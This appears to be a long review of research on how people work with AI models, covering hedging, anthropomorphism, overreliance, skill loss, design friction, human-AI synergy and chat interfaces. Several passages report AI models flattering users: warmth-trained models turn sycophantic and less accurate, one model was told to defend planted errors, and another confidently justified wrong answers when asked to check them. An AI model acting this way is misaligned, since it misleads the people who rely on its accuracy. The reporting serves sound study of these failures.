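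Each hedging phrase had a fairly stable meaning within one kind of task. For GPT-5, the average gap between a phrase's usual confidence and the confidence of a new sentence using it was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.26 when the task changed. Different phrases also stood for nearly the same confidence. Models ranked phrases in a similar order from task to task, but for most models this was largely because sentences with no hedge ranked highest. Even a model that hedged perfectly by this measure could mislead, since it may give the same wrong answer every time.

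### Treating a machine as a person

A fluent reply can still read like an encyclopedia entry. Assistants also use "I", express sympathy and make jokes, and these human-like traits may affect how much users rely on their answers, separately from fluency.

The ELIZA effect, named after Weizenbaum's program, is the tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to a program because of how it converses. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with ELIZA, even though she had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program.

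In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested whether people respond socially to computers. In one study, people worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated the computer's performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more highly than those who used a different computer or paper, as if they were being polite to it. The participants were experienced computer users, and people in these studies typically denied that they would be polite to a machine. Nass concluded that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without believing that computers are people.

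Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment and did not find the effect. She suggests that people respond socially to new technology and stop once they are used to it. If so, social responses to chat assistants might also fade, although these assistants give people far more to respond to than a desktop computer did.

A human manner doesn't always make people rely more on an assistant. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 people answers from a simulated assistant. People rated the information as more accurate when a voice also read it aloud. Saying "I" instead of "the system" raised those ratings in only one of the contexts tested, so a voice seems to matter more than a pronoun. In Kim and colleagues' study, "I'm not sure" made the system seem no more human than plain answers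 did, and people were less willing to use it again. In the experiments on personal conflicts described earlier, a warm style did not make flattering advice significantly more persuasive.

### Warmth and accuracy

A human manner can also change the answers themselves. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had the assistant's replies in real ChatGPT conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to write in that style, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

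The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across tasks. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

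Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Their error rates stayed about the same or fell, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest one on the knowledge test, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

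Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from people, who often soften or avoid an unwelcome truth to be kind. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Their experiment shows that a simple, common way of training a model to be friendlier can make it less accurate. More elaborate training may avoid this, and merely instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects.

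### What a human manner is good for

People already know how to hold a conversation, so an interface with a human manner saves them from learning commands or keywords. It may also help them ask about embarrassing things, such as a medical symptom, because it behaves like a person but nobody is there to judge. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people talked to a human-looking interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing personal things than those who believed a person did, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

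Conversation also prompts people to explain what they are thinking, which can expose a mistake. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe a beginner at the board game Othello who told the assistant that a move was safe because White couldn't take the corner next. The assistant pointed out that White could take it along a diagonal, and the player replied that they hadn't realised diagonals counted. Someone who asks only for the best move may never discover such a misunderstanding.

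These are good reasons to let people talk to machines in their own words, but weaker reasons to give the machine a warm personality, because the Othello player would have learned the same thing from a dry correction.

### Signs of overreliance

Most studies measure overreliance from the final answer, which doesn't show how people reached it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who worked with GPT-4. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model to include plausible errors, such as false admission prices, and measured how much these affected the finished work.

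They used software to group similar stretches of activity and found five patterns:

- In the trip task, people who relied too much copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- Focused reading of the task at the start appeared among people with low overreliance and never among those with high overreliance.
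- When ranking equipment, people with high overreliance went back to the assistant for each item. Others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
- In the summary task, people with high overreliance scrolled roughly through the page and pasted long passages at the end, while others made small changes in particular places.
- Some people with high overreliance paused, apparently in doubt, before questioning the assistant, and then accepted its answer anyway.

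The pausing pattern came from only nine people, but it is easy to explain. The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, so asking it for reasons only made its mistakes more convincing. A search engine or the original article would have been a better check.

These correlations don't show that pasting less would make anyone more careful. Pasting can also be sensible when the text is right. A warning based on these signs would interrupt some people who had already checked the answer.

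### What happens to people's own skills

Accepting a correct answer can still hurt a user who later has to work without the assistant. The strongest experimental evidence comes from schools. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned classes totalling nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or without AI. Compared with the group without AI, students who used the ordinary chat scored 48 per cent higher during practice but 17 per cent lower in a later exam that everyone took without help. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

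Li and colleagues compared adults who all had the same assistant. Beginners solved one puzzle in Connect Four or Othello with help from GPT-5.5, then one or two similar puzzles alone. The assistant always had access to the best next move and gave it on request, so users could either have the game explained or just be told where to play.

Among the 111 Othello players, those who more often asked the assistant for the solution did better while it was available (a correlation of +0.38) but worse when they later played alone (−0.22). Those who more often explained their thinking to the assistant did better alone later (+0.36). One player opened with "Where?!" and then typed "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. That player won the game with 33 of the 64 discs but averaged 24 in the next two. Another asked about general principles, lost badly with the assistant and called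 it unhelpful, but then averaged 36 discs alone.

People who explain their thinking may simply be more interested in the game. The correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for an unaided first move and self-rated skill, but these measures barely predicted how well people played. The researchers showed experimentally that rewording a message as a request for the next move makes the assistant more likely to give it, but not that changing how people talk to the assistant would change how well they play later.

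The study also found no loss of skill on average. In later games, players who had used the assistant held an average of 0.25 more discs than 100 people who had never had it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the assistant's users rated their own success higher.

In a well-known experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) found that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of their own essays. Co-author Pattie Maes had argued for delegating to software in 1997. Less brain activity is expected when a machine does part of a task, and it isn't evidence of lasting damage. Another well-known study, Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), found that heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but the survey doesn't establish whether AI weakened their thinking or people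 who dislike such thinking use more AI.

Evidence from experienced professionals is scarcer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This would be a serious loss of skill if the AI caused it, but doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, and other things may have changed over the same months. The system also detected growths rather than conversing with doctors. Experiments support the claim that unrestricted help can impair learning, but there is not yet comparable evidence that chat assistants erode skills people already have.

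### Making the user do more

Designers can add friction to an assistant, which means deliberately making it less convenient so that people stay involved. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chat assistant, each with a different friction. Twenty-four people each wrote 50 to 80 words with each version, with an ordinary ChatGPT-style chat, and with no assistant. After an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, they tried to recall their texts and to recognise their own sentences among similar ones.

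| Friction | Gain in ownership over ordinary chat (scale 1–5) | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts need 20 words, and replies are half as long as the prompt | +1.92 | Yes | No |
| The user drafts an answer before seeing the reply | +1.04 | No | No |
| The user holds down four keys to see the reply | +1.00 | Yes | No |
| The reply disappears after 15 seconds | +1.21 | Yes | No |
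| Each reply is one sentence long | +1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant only asks questions | +2.25 | Yes | Yes |

All six versions increased effort, time and the sense of ownership. With the ordinary chat, people recalled 38 per cent of what they had written. Questions alone raised this by 40 percentage points. Drafting an answer first did not significantly help, perhaps because people could still adopt the polished text that the assistant wrote afterwards. In the two versions that improved recognition, people put the final text together themselves.

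A single question measured ownership here, and people meant different things by ownership, including having had the idea, having chosen the words and being able to defend the text. *Who Thinks First? (2026)*, an experiment in which users must engage with the task to unlock AI help, uses separate questions about control, satisfaction with the text and willingness to publish it under one's own name.

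People who wrote without an assistant recalled 88 per cent of their text, felt the most ownership and finished faster on average than with any of the six frictions. For an 80-word paragraph on a familiar topic, a deliberately awkward assistant seems to have little advantage over none. It may help more on longer tasks that people can't do alone, but Chen and Gero did not test these. They also measured memory for the text within the same session, which doesn't show whether people became better writers.

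Some participants found ways around the frictions. One reached the minimum prompt length by typing repeated letters, and another pasted in the assistant's earlier replies. Others objected that the help didn't suit what they were doing. One already had an argument and wanted facts to support it, but the assistant kept asking questions. Many said they would like to switch between questions and direct help. ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, lets students do this. An optional mode would suit someone who wants to learn, but a student who only wants to finish the homework can leave it off.

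## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

In the refund example, Ana made 92 correct decisions out of 100 with an assistant that was right 80 times. To measure what they gained by working together, we also need to know how many decisions Ana would have gotten right alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, write H for the performance of the person alone, AI for that of the AI alone, and HAI for that of the two together. They distinguish two outcomes:

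- augmentation, where HAI > H, so the person does better with the AI than without it;
- synergy, where HAI > max(H, AI), so the pair does better than whichever of the two is better alone.

If Ana would have made 85 correct decisions alone, her 92 with the assistant shows both augmentation and synergy, because it is higher than her own score and the assistant's 80. Ben made 68 correct decisions with the same assistant. If he would have made 60 alone, the assistant augmented his work, but there was no synergy, because the assistant alone scored higher than the two together. Researchers who never tested the AI alone would record Ben's result simply as a success.

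### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Some experiments measure accuracy and others measure time or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues convert each result into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

g = J × (average of the pairs − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

The baseline for augmentation is the person alone, and the baseline for synergy is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. J corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences, and is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants in two separate groups. For example, if 20 people working alone average 70 points, 20 people with AI average 75, and the standard deviation is 10, then J is 0.98 and g is 0.98 × (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect,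 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The 2024 analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all too early to have involved chat assistants. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

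| | 2024: mostly decision aids | 2026: generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |
| When the AI explains its output | No significant difference | More augmentation |
| When person and AI do different parts of the task | No significant difference | More augmentation and more synergy |

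In both analyses, AI helps people do better than they would alone, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. An augmentation of 0.53 means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. Synergy looks slightly worse in the newer analysis, but there is little reason to think that generative AI has made it rarer. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

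More surprisingly, generative AI hasn't made synergy more common. In the 2024 data, synergy averaged −0.27 for decisions but +0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The positive figure came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore expected work on generative AI and creation tasks to be especially fruitful. That work may still be fruitful, since only 54 of the newer experiments tested the AI alone, and those may not be typical.

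The augmentation figures may be somewhat too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments showed larger gains over people working alone, as we would expect if small experiments with disappointing results often went unpublished.

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor division of labour made a significant difference, though only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance. The newer results are more encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues call them exploratory. They tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. The link between explanations and better results also appears only for augmentation, the improvement over a person working alone. If explanations mainly lead people to accept the answers of an AI that is stronger than they are, people's scores will rise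 towards the AI's but not beyond it.

Feedback may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 2024 data and finds better synergy in experiments that both explained the AI's output and told participants how their decisions had turned out. This fits Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, where workers could learn when Marvin failed only because they saw the correct label each time.

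AI agents did nearly all the work on the newer analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company also checked samples of 30, agreeing with 90 per cent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These small checks support the overall averages more than they support the findings about division of labour, because deciding whether an experiment divided the work takes more judgement than copying a number.

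### Hotel reviews and birds

In the 2024 data, synergy averaged +0.46 when people were better than the AI alone and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, or identified which of ten species a bird belonged to. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves, so that it was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks.

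Two imaginary pairs serve as benchmarks for the real scores. One picks at random between the person's answer and the AI's. The other picks a right answer whenever either of them has one. If the person and the AI make mistakes independently, the second pair fails only when both are wrong, so it scores 1 − 0.27 × 0.45, or 88 per cent, on hotel reviews.

| Share of correct answers | Hotel reviews | Birds |
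|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Picking one of the two answers at random | 64% | 77% |
| Real pairs | 69% | 90% |
| Always picking a right answer when one exists | 88% | 95% |

With hotel reviews, the pairs did worse than the AI alone and only a little better than if they had picked at random between the person's answer and the AI's. Each review has only two possible answers, so whenever the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 48 per cent of reviews, and the AI is right in 69 per cent of those cases. To score 69 per cent overall, the pairs must have settled about 60 per cent of the disagreements correctly, so they would have done better if the person had always accepted the AI's answer.

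With birds, either the person or the AI, but not both, is right in about 36 per cent of cases, and the pairs must have chosen the right answer in about 86 per cent of these. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, since someone who can tell two woodpeckers apart can see when the AI has confused them. But being better isn't always enough, because Cabrera and colleagues also had people classify satellite images, and the same AI did not significantly improve their results even though they scored about 90 per cent alone.

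The bottom row of the table is only a rough guide because it assumes that people's errors and the AI's are independent. If both tend to fail on the same items, there is less to gain from choosing well between their answers. The AI's errors were also concentrated in two difficult groups of items. Of the 30 items each person saw, the AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary ones right, but only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in the other. For hotels, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

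The pair scores appear to come from the version of the experiment in which a message warned people about items in the difficult groups, for example that the AI was 20 per cent accurate on reviews of that type. The warnings worked for birds. On the two woodpecker species, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people with no AI, but people who also saw the warnings did not do worse.

For hotel reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve results on the difficult items, although people could have used them without reading any reviews. If the AI is right 20 per cent of the time and there are only two answers, the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer after every warning would have got 26 of the 30 right (19 + 3 + 4), or 87 per cent. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the warnings didn't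 make it clear enough what people should do.

### Should people step aside when the AI is stronger?

Vaccaro and colleagues call for better ways of combining people and AI. They don't recommend that people leave a task to the AI whenever it is better at it. These results seem to support that rule, since the hotel participants lowered the score by getting involved, but several objections limit how far it applies.

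An AI's score when working alone usually depends on somebody having already stated the task in full. In the Oxford medical trial, models given the complete scenario were far better at naming relevant conditions than people who had the models' help. But doctors had written down every symptom in those scenarios, so the "AI alone" result also relied on their work. A patient at home can't be left out, because nobody else knows where it hurts. This problem with the comparison matters more when the person has more of the necessary information that nobody else has, and much less for hotel reviews, which the AI receives in full.

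The rule also treats people's contribution as fixed, when it depends on how the work is organised. In most of the 2024 experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person had the last word. Vaccaro and colleagues describe three experiments that divided the work in advance:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing patients: therapists gave feedback on which measurements mattered, and the AI made the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
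| Classifying images: the AI passed on those it expected the person to do better | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts: the person edited the AI's draft (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the first two cases, the AI was stronger and the person still added a good deal. The image classifier estimated for each item whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right, which the hotel participants failed to do. Dividing the work doesn't guarantee a gain, however. With the summaries, the person was better alone, and starting from the AI's draft lowered the score.

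Average accuracy also leaves out how much each mistake costs. As an invented example, suppose a shop handles 1,000 refund claims. The AI alone makes 50 mistakes, 45 costing £20 each and five costing £2,000 each, for a total of £10,900. With an employee involved there are 80 mistakes, but only one costs £2,000 and the rest cost £20 each, for a total of £3,580. The pair is less accurate, but its mistakes cost £7,320 less. A full comparison would also count the employee's wages and any time customers spent waiting for her. The meta-analyses also leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, because there would be no separate scores to compare.

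A company can be responsible for a system without having an employee approve each of its answers. Another common objection is that a person must be responsible for the decision, and the ruling against Air Canada supports this, as the airline had to answer for its chatbot's mistake. But an employee who approves 500 answers a day unread takes the blame without any real control, and one who reads them all but overrules correct ones makes the results worse. Responsibility gives people a reason to test the system, decide when to use it and handle complaints, but less reason to have the last word on every case.

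People who leave decisions to the AI also stop practising. The Turkish students who used an ordinary chat did better during practice but worse in the exam, and comparing scores within one session would have shown only the improvement. A shop that wants its employees to be able to check the AI next year may have good reason to let them regularly handle some claims themselves, even if they make a few more mistakes today. They wouldn't need to overrule the AI on the remaining claims.

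The rule therefore holds for a fairly narrow kind of task, in which the AI receives all the relevant information, its mistakes aren't unusually harmful, and nobody has found a good way to identify the cases where people do better. Sorting hotel reviews may have met these conditions until Cabrera and colleagues wrote their warnings. Answering a customer's complaint often doesn't meet them, because the employee knows things about the stock and the customer that nobody has written down.

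### Consultants at work

Field experiments use more realistic tasks but seldom test the AI alone, so they can't measure synergy. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4 and found that it improved their work on some tasks and harmed it on another. They called the uneven boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged frontier."

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, examine how 244 consultants went about one business problem with GPT-4. The consultants had to recommend a brand and write a persuasive memo to the chief executive. From nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model, the researchers identified three working styles:

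- Cyborgs (60 per cent) worked with the AI at every step. They broke the task into parts, questioned its answers and pointed out contradictions.
- Centaurs (14 per cent) directed the analysis themselves and used the AI for particular jobs, such as explaining a method or improving their own text.
- Self-automators (27 per cent) handed over the whole job and accepted the result with few or no changes.

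Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Their memos and the cyborgs' were about equally persuasive, and both were more persuasive than the self-automators'. The cyborgs were less accurate than the centaurs even though they did much of what careful users are supposed to do. When they asked the AI to check its work, it sometimes justified the wrong answer so confidently that they accepted it.

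Candelon and colleagues also report that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the field, cyborgs learned how to work with AI, and self-automators did neither. But the consultants chose their own styles, and those who already understood the problem may have felt less need to consult the AI at every step. Because of this, and because there were only about 34 centaurs, the comparison can't show that a cyborg would become more accurate by working like a centaur.

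### Teams at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with a human colleague. In 2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the results.

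| | Gain in quality over one person without AI (standard deviations) | Chose their own best idea to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | About 50% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | About 37% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | About 37% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, using half the working time. AI also supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose marketable ones, but those with AI did not differ in this way.

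A second person added little to average quality once AI was available, but may have helped produce exceptional ideas. One person without AI produced a solution in the top tenth 5.8 per cent of the time, and the rate for two people with AI was 9.2 percentage points higher. For one person with AI, the increase was small and could be due to chance. The difference between pairs and individuals with AI fell just short of statistical significance.

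Everyone first produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Groups with AI had better ideas but were less likely to choose their best one, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The researchers suggest that the AI's agreeable replies may have made people less critical, or that people knew ideas less well when they hadn't fully worked them out themselves. The better ideas more than made up for the poorer choices, but a group that combined the AI's ideas with the judgement of two people working without it might have done even better.

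Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, but the experiment didn't test how GPT-4 would have scored on its own. Solutions written with AI averaged almost 900 words, compared with about 380 for people working alone, and their length may explain some of the higher ratings.

### Advertisements made with an agent

At Procter & Gamble, people had to ask the AI for help. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an agent that could act directly on the shared work. They randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o, and gave each pair 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements for a think tank's report as they could. Every ten seconds, the software gave the agent a chance to act. The agent could write messages, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit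 an advertisement.

People working with an agent each produced 50 per cent more advertisements than people working with another person. Two people together still produced more than one person with an agent, so the result doesn't show that an agent was worth more than a colleague. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which probably slowed them down. On a scale from 1 to 7, raters scored the text of advertisements made with an agent 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower, so the jagged frontier between what AI does well and badly fell within a single task.

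The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Those made with an agent did about as well overall as those made by two people, measured by clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Advertisements with better text tended to get slightly more clicks and longer reading times, but the two groups' advertisements differed too little in quality to give either group a clear lead.

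Working with an agent also changed what people did. They sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human partner, and made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text. The agent did 58 per cent of the writing, whereas a human partner did 50 per cent on average. More of the messages were about the task and fewer were friendly or personal, even though nobody had told participants what kind of partner they had. (Of those with an agent who answered the question afterwards, 94.5 per cent had worked it out.)

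People who left more of the writing to the agent got better text, but their advertisements were more alike and they submitted fewer of them. Among people paired with an agent, those who kept their messages to the task made better advertisements, whereas in human pairs, friendlier conversation went with higher output. Ju and Aral randomised only the partner, so these patterns may not show what would happen if someone changed their style. For example, people who are comfortable with AI may both write brisker messages and get more out of it.

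## The case against chat as the main interface

People who made advertisements with an agent could see the advertisement on a shared screen and change it themselves. A plain chat window offers only a box to type in and a column of earlier messages. The argument against making this the main way to work with AI has five steps:

1. Many goals are hard to put into words.
2. An empty text box doesn't show what the system can do.
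3. A conversation that runs in a single line makes it hard to compare versions, change part of one or return to an earlier one.
4. Other interfaces avoid these problems without creating worse ones.
5. Chat is therefore the wrong default for much of the work people do with AI.

Without the fourth step, the argument shows only that chat has faults.

### Putting a goal into words

Commands used to be the hard part of using a computer, but Nielsen points out in *Aided Prompt Understanding* that people now have to be able to say what they want. In *The Articulation Barrier*, Nielsen (2023) estimated that half the population of rich countries can't write well enough to use ChatGPT well, and that perhaps 10 per cent can make advanced use of such systems. He had no data on writing, so he relied on an OECD survey of reading, in which about half the adults in most rich countries had trouble drawing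 meaning from longer texts. A reading test is a weak guide to how well people write requests, especially when they can correct a clumsy request in the next message.

Good writers have trouble too. Nielsen gives the example of department heads who write specifications for new software and almost never get what their departments need. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens with language models. The gulf of envisioning is the gap between a person's initial idea and a request that anticipates what the model could do with it. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may want a heartfelt five-minute toast for a best friend's retirement, with a joke and a mention of golf. People who write the toast themselves settle these details as they plan it, but people who ask a model for it have to settle them beforehand or leave them to the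 model.

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps:

- The capability gap is not knowing how to turn a goal into a task the model can do. Someone who wants two pages cut to one may never have thought about which points should survive.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request, when a small change of wording can produce a very different result.
- The intentionality gap is having no clear idea of the result to compare the reply with. Users may then settle on the first version and make only small changes to it.

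This account is a theory based partly on older research into how people solve problems, and the paper doesn't test it on users. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence from observing people without AI expertise as they wrote instructions for a chatbot. Participants tried ideas as they came to mind instead of testing them systematically, expected the model to take instructions as a person would, and generalized from too few results. However, the study used an early model, and writing standing rules for a chatbot is harder than asking it to write a letter.

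Better models can narrow the instruction gap, since they need less careful wording. They help less with the other two gaps, which come from what the user hasn't yet decided. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core design problem, and calls for easier ways to guide models and for models that understand users better. Chat helps a little, because a draft or a good question can show users what they forgot to decide. But users still have to describe what they want changed, even when they could more easily recognise it among several examples.

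### The empty box

Graphical interfaces show people what they can do, which Nielsen considers their main strength. Someone who has never heard of footnotes, for example, can find them in a word processor's menu. A text box shows people almost nothing about what they can do. Subramonyam and colleagues note that ChatGPT's opening page offered sample requests, but these were too general to help anyone plan a specific task.

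Menus work for programs with a limited number of functions, but no menu could list everything a chat assistant can do. Users can ask the assistant whether it can do something, but its answer may be wrong. A more promising approach is to show options once the task is known. For someone writing a toast, a model could generate a slider for length, a choice of tone and a space for anecdotes. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) is about how users can shape interfaces that a model generates for them.

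Such controls would remind someone to think about length before reading a ten-minute speech. But the model also decides which controls to leave out. If Taylor is leaving after a quarrel with the company and there is no control for subjects to avoid, the user may not think to mention it. The user also has to work out a new layout for every task, whereas a text box always works the same way.

### Moving a cup

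Suppose the shop employee has a picture for a sale, with a coffee machine in the middle and three white cups to its left. She wants to move the middle cup just to the right of the machine. When she asks for this in a chat, the cup lands at the edge of the picture. She types "closer", and now it touches the machine. If the model redraws the whole picture each time, the machine's handle may have changed too, so she has to check everything again. If she can move the cup by hand instead, she drags it, watches it move and lets go. She can press undo if she doesn't like the result.

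Words become more useful when a change applies to many things at once. Suppose a drag or a click takes four seconds, and writing a request, waiting and checking the result takes 30 (the numbers are made up). Changing one cup in a picture is much faster by hand, but giving every cup a blue rim is faster with a written request once there are eight or more. Words can also describe changes that dragging can't make, such as making the picture feel like a Sunday morning.

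Pointing and language also work together. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) added direct manipulation to a ChatGPT-style system. The user can select a word and type "synonym", and only that word changes. The software gives the model the rest of the passage with a blank where the selection was, asks for a new version of the selected part alone, and inserts it, so the rest of the text stays the same whatever the model writes. In a drawing, the user can type "draw a black line from here to there", then drag a petal onto "here" and a point onto "there". The software replaces those words with the petal's identifier and the point's coordinates. Each request then becomes a button for applying it to something else.

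Twelve people used both DirectGPT and a copy of ChatGPT to edit stories, code and simple drawings, for a total of 288 tasks. Both interfaces used GPT-3.5.

| | Chat | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 117 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Requests per task | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Words per request | 20 | 6 |
| Tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 35% | 8% |
| Participants' rating of how close they came to the target (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.8 |

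The paper also reports that participants were 25 per cent more successful with DirectGPT. That figure appears to come from the participants' own ratings in the last row, not from an independent check of the results.

For code, the ratings hardly differed. Participants could write "the first inner loop" and be understood, but one of them called describing a place in a long text "horrible". Pointing therefore helps more when the parts of the work lack convenient names. It also suits changes to particular elements, which made up three of the four tasks in each set. For changes to the whole piece, such as putting a story into the future tense, everyone just typed.

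The comparison somewhat disadvantaged chat, because participants couldn't abandon a bad conversation and start a new one. GPT-3.5 also made mistakes that a newer model might avoid. For example, it often removed the eyes from a smiley face when asked to remove only the nose. But pointing would still be useful with a perfect model. Masson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a hidden person played the computer, and participants still preferred to combine pointing with words.

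Eight of the twelve participants addressed the chat version as they would a person, for example by thanking or encouraging it, but wrote short commands in DirectGPT. One explained that DirectGPT "did not feel like an assistant with whom I have to converse".

### One line of messages

Most chats add each new version of a piece of work below the last. *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight heavy users, five of them software developers and three interface researchers. Six copied important results into separate documents to avoid losing them. Seven edited the assistant's text themselves instead of asking for a revision, and seven had trouble trying another approach without losing their place or cluttering the conversation. One was afraid to ask for changes to something that was 90 per cent right, in case the model spoiled the parts that were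 already good. A sample of eight is too small to show how common these problems are, but the participants knew the tools well, so lack of practice is an unlikely cause.

Amin and colleagues then built a chat in which users can start a new branch from any message and see all the branches on a map. Twenty-four people used it for their own work over five days. They still wrote in the chat, and used the map to find earlier ideas and compare alternatives. Some kept their old habits, and some couldn't tell which earlier messages a branch still included. The study had no comparison group using only chat, so it can't show whether the map improved people's work.

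Branching can also help the model, because abandoned ideas no longer fill its context. In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), replies were better with branching in 20 of 30 programming scenarios, no different in nine and slightly worse in one. The largest gain, one point out of ten, came when a conversation had explored two incompatible designs and the model mixed them up.

Nielsen summarises several newer experiments on creative work, including Choi and Hyun's test of CogChat, which stores a designer's concepts and the connections between them as a graph. If a designer uses "warm" to mean a rough texture, the graph keeps that meaning, whereas an ordinary chatbot may later treat "warm" as a colour. Before each reply, the software gives the model only the 20 or so most relevant concepts. It also asks questions with suggested answers. With CogChat, nine professional designers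 needed 5.1 turns per task, compared with 9.4 in plain chat, and finished 28 per cent sooner.

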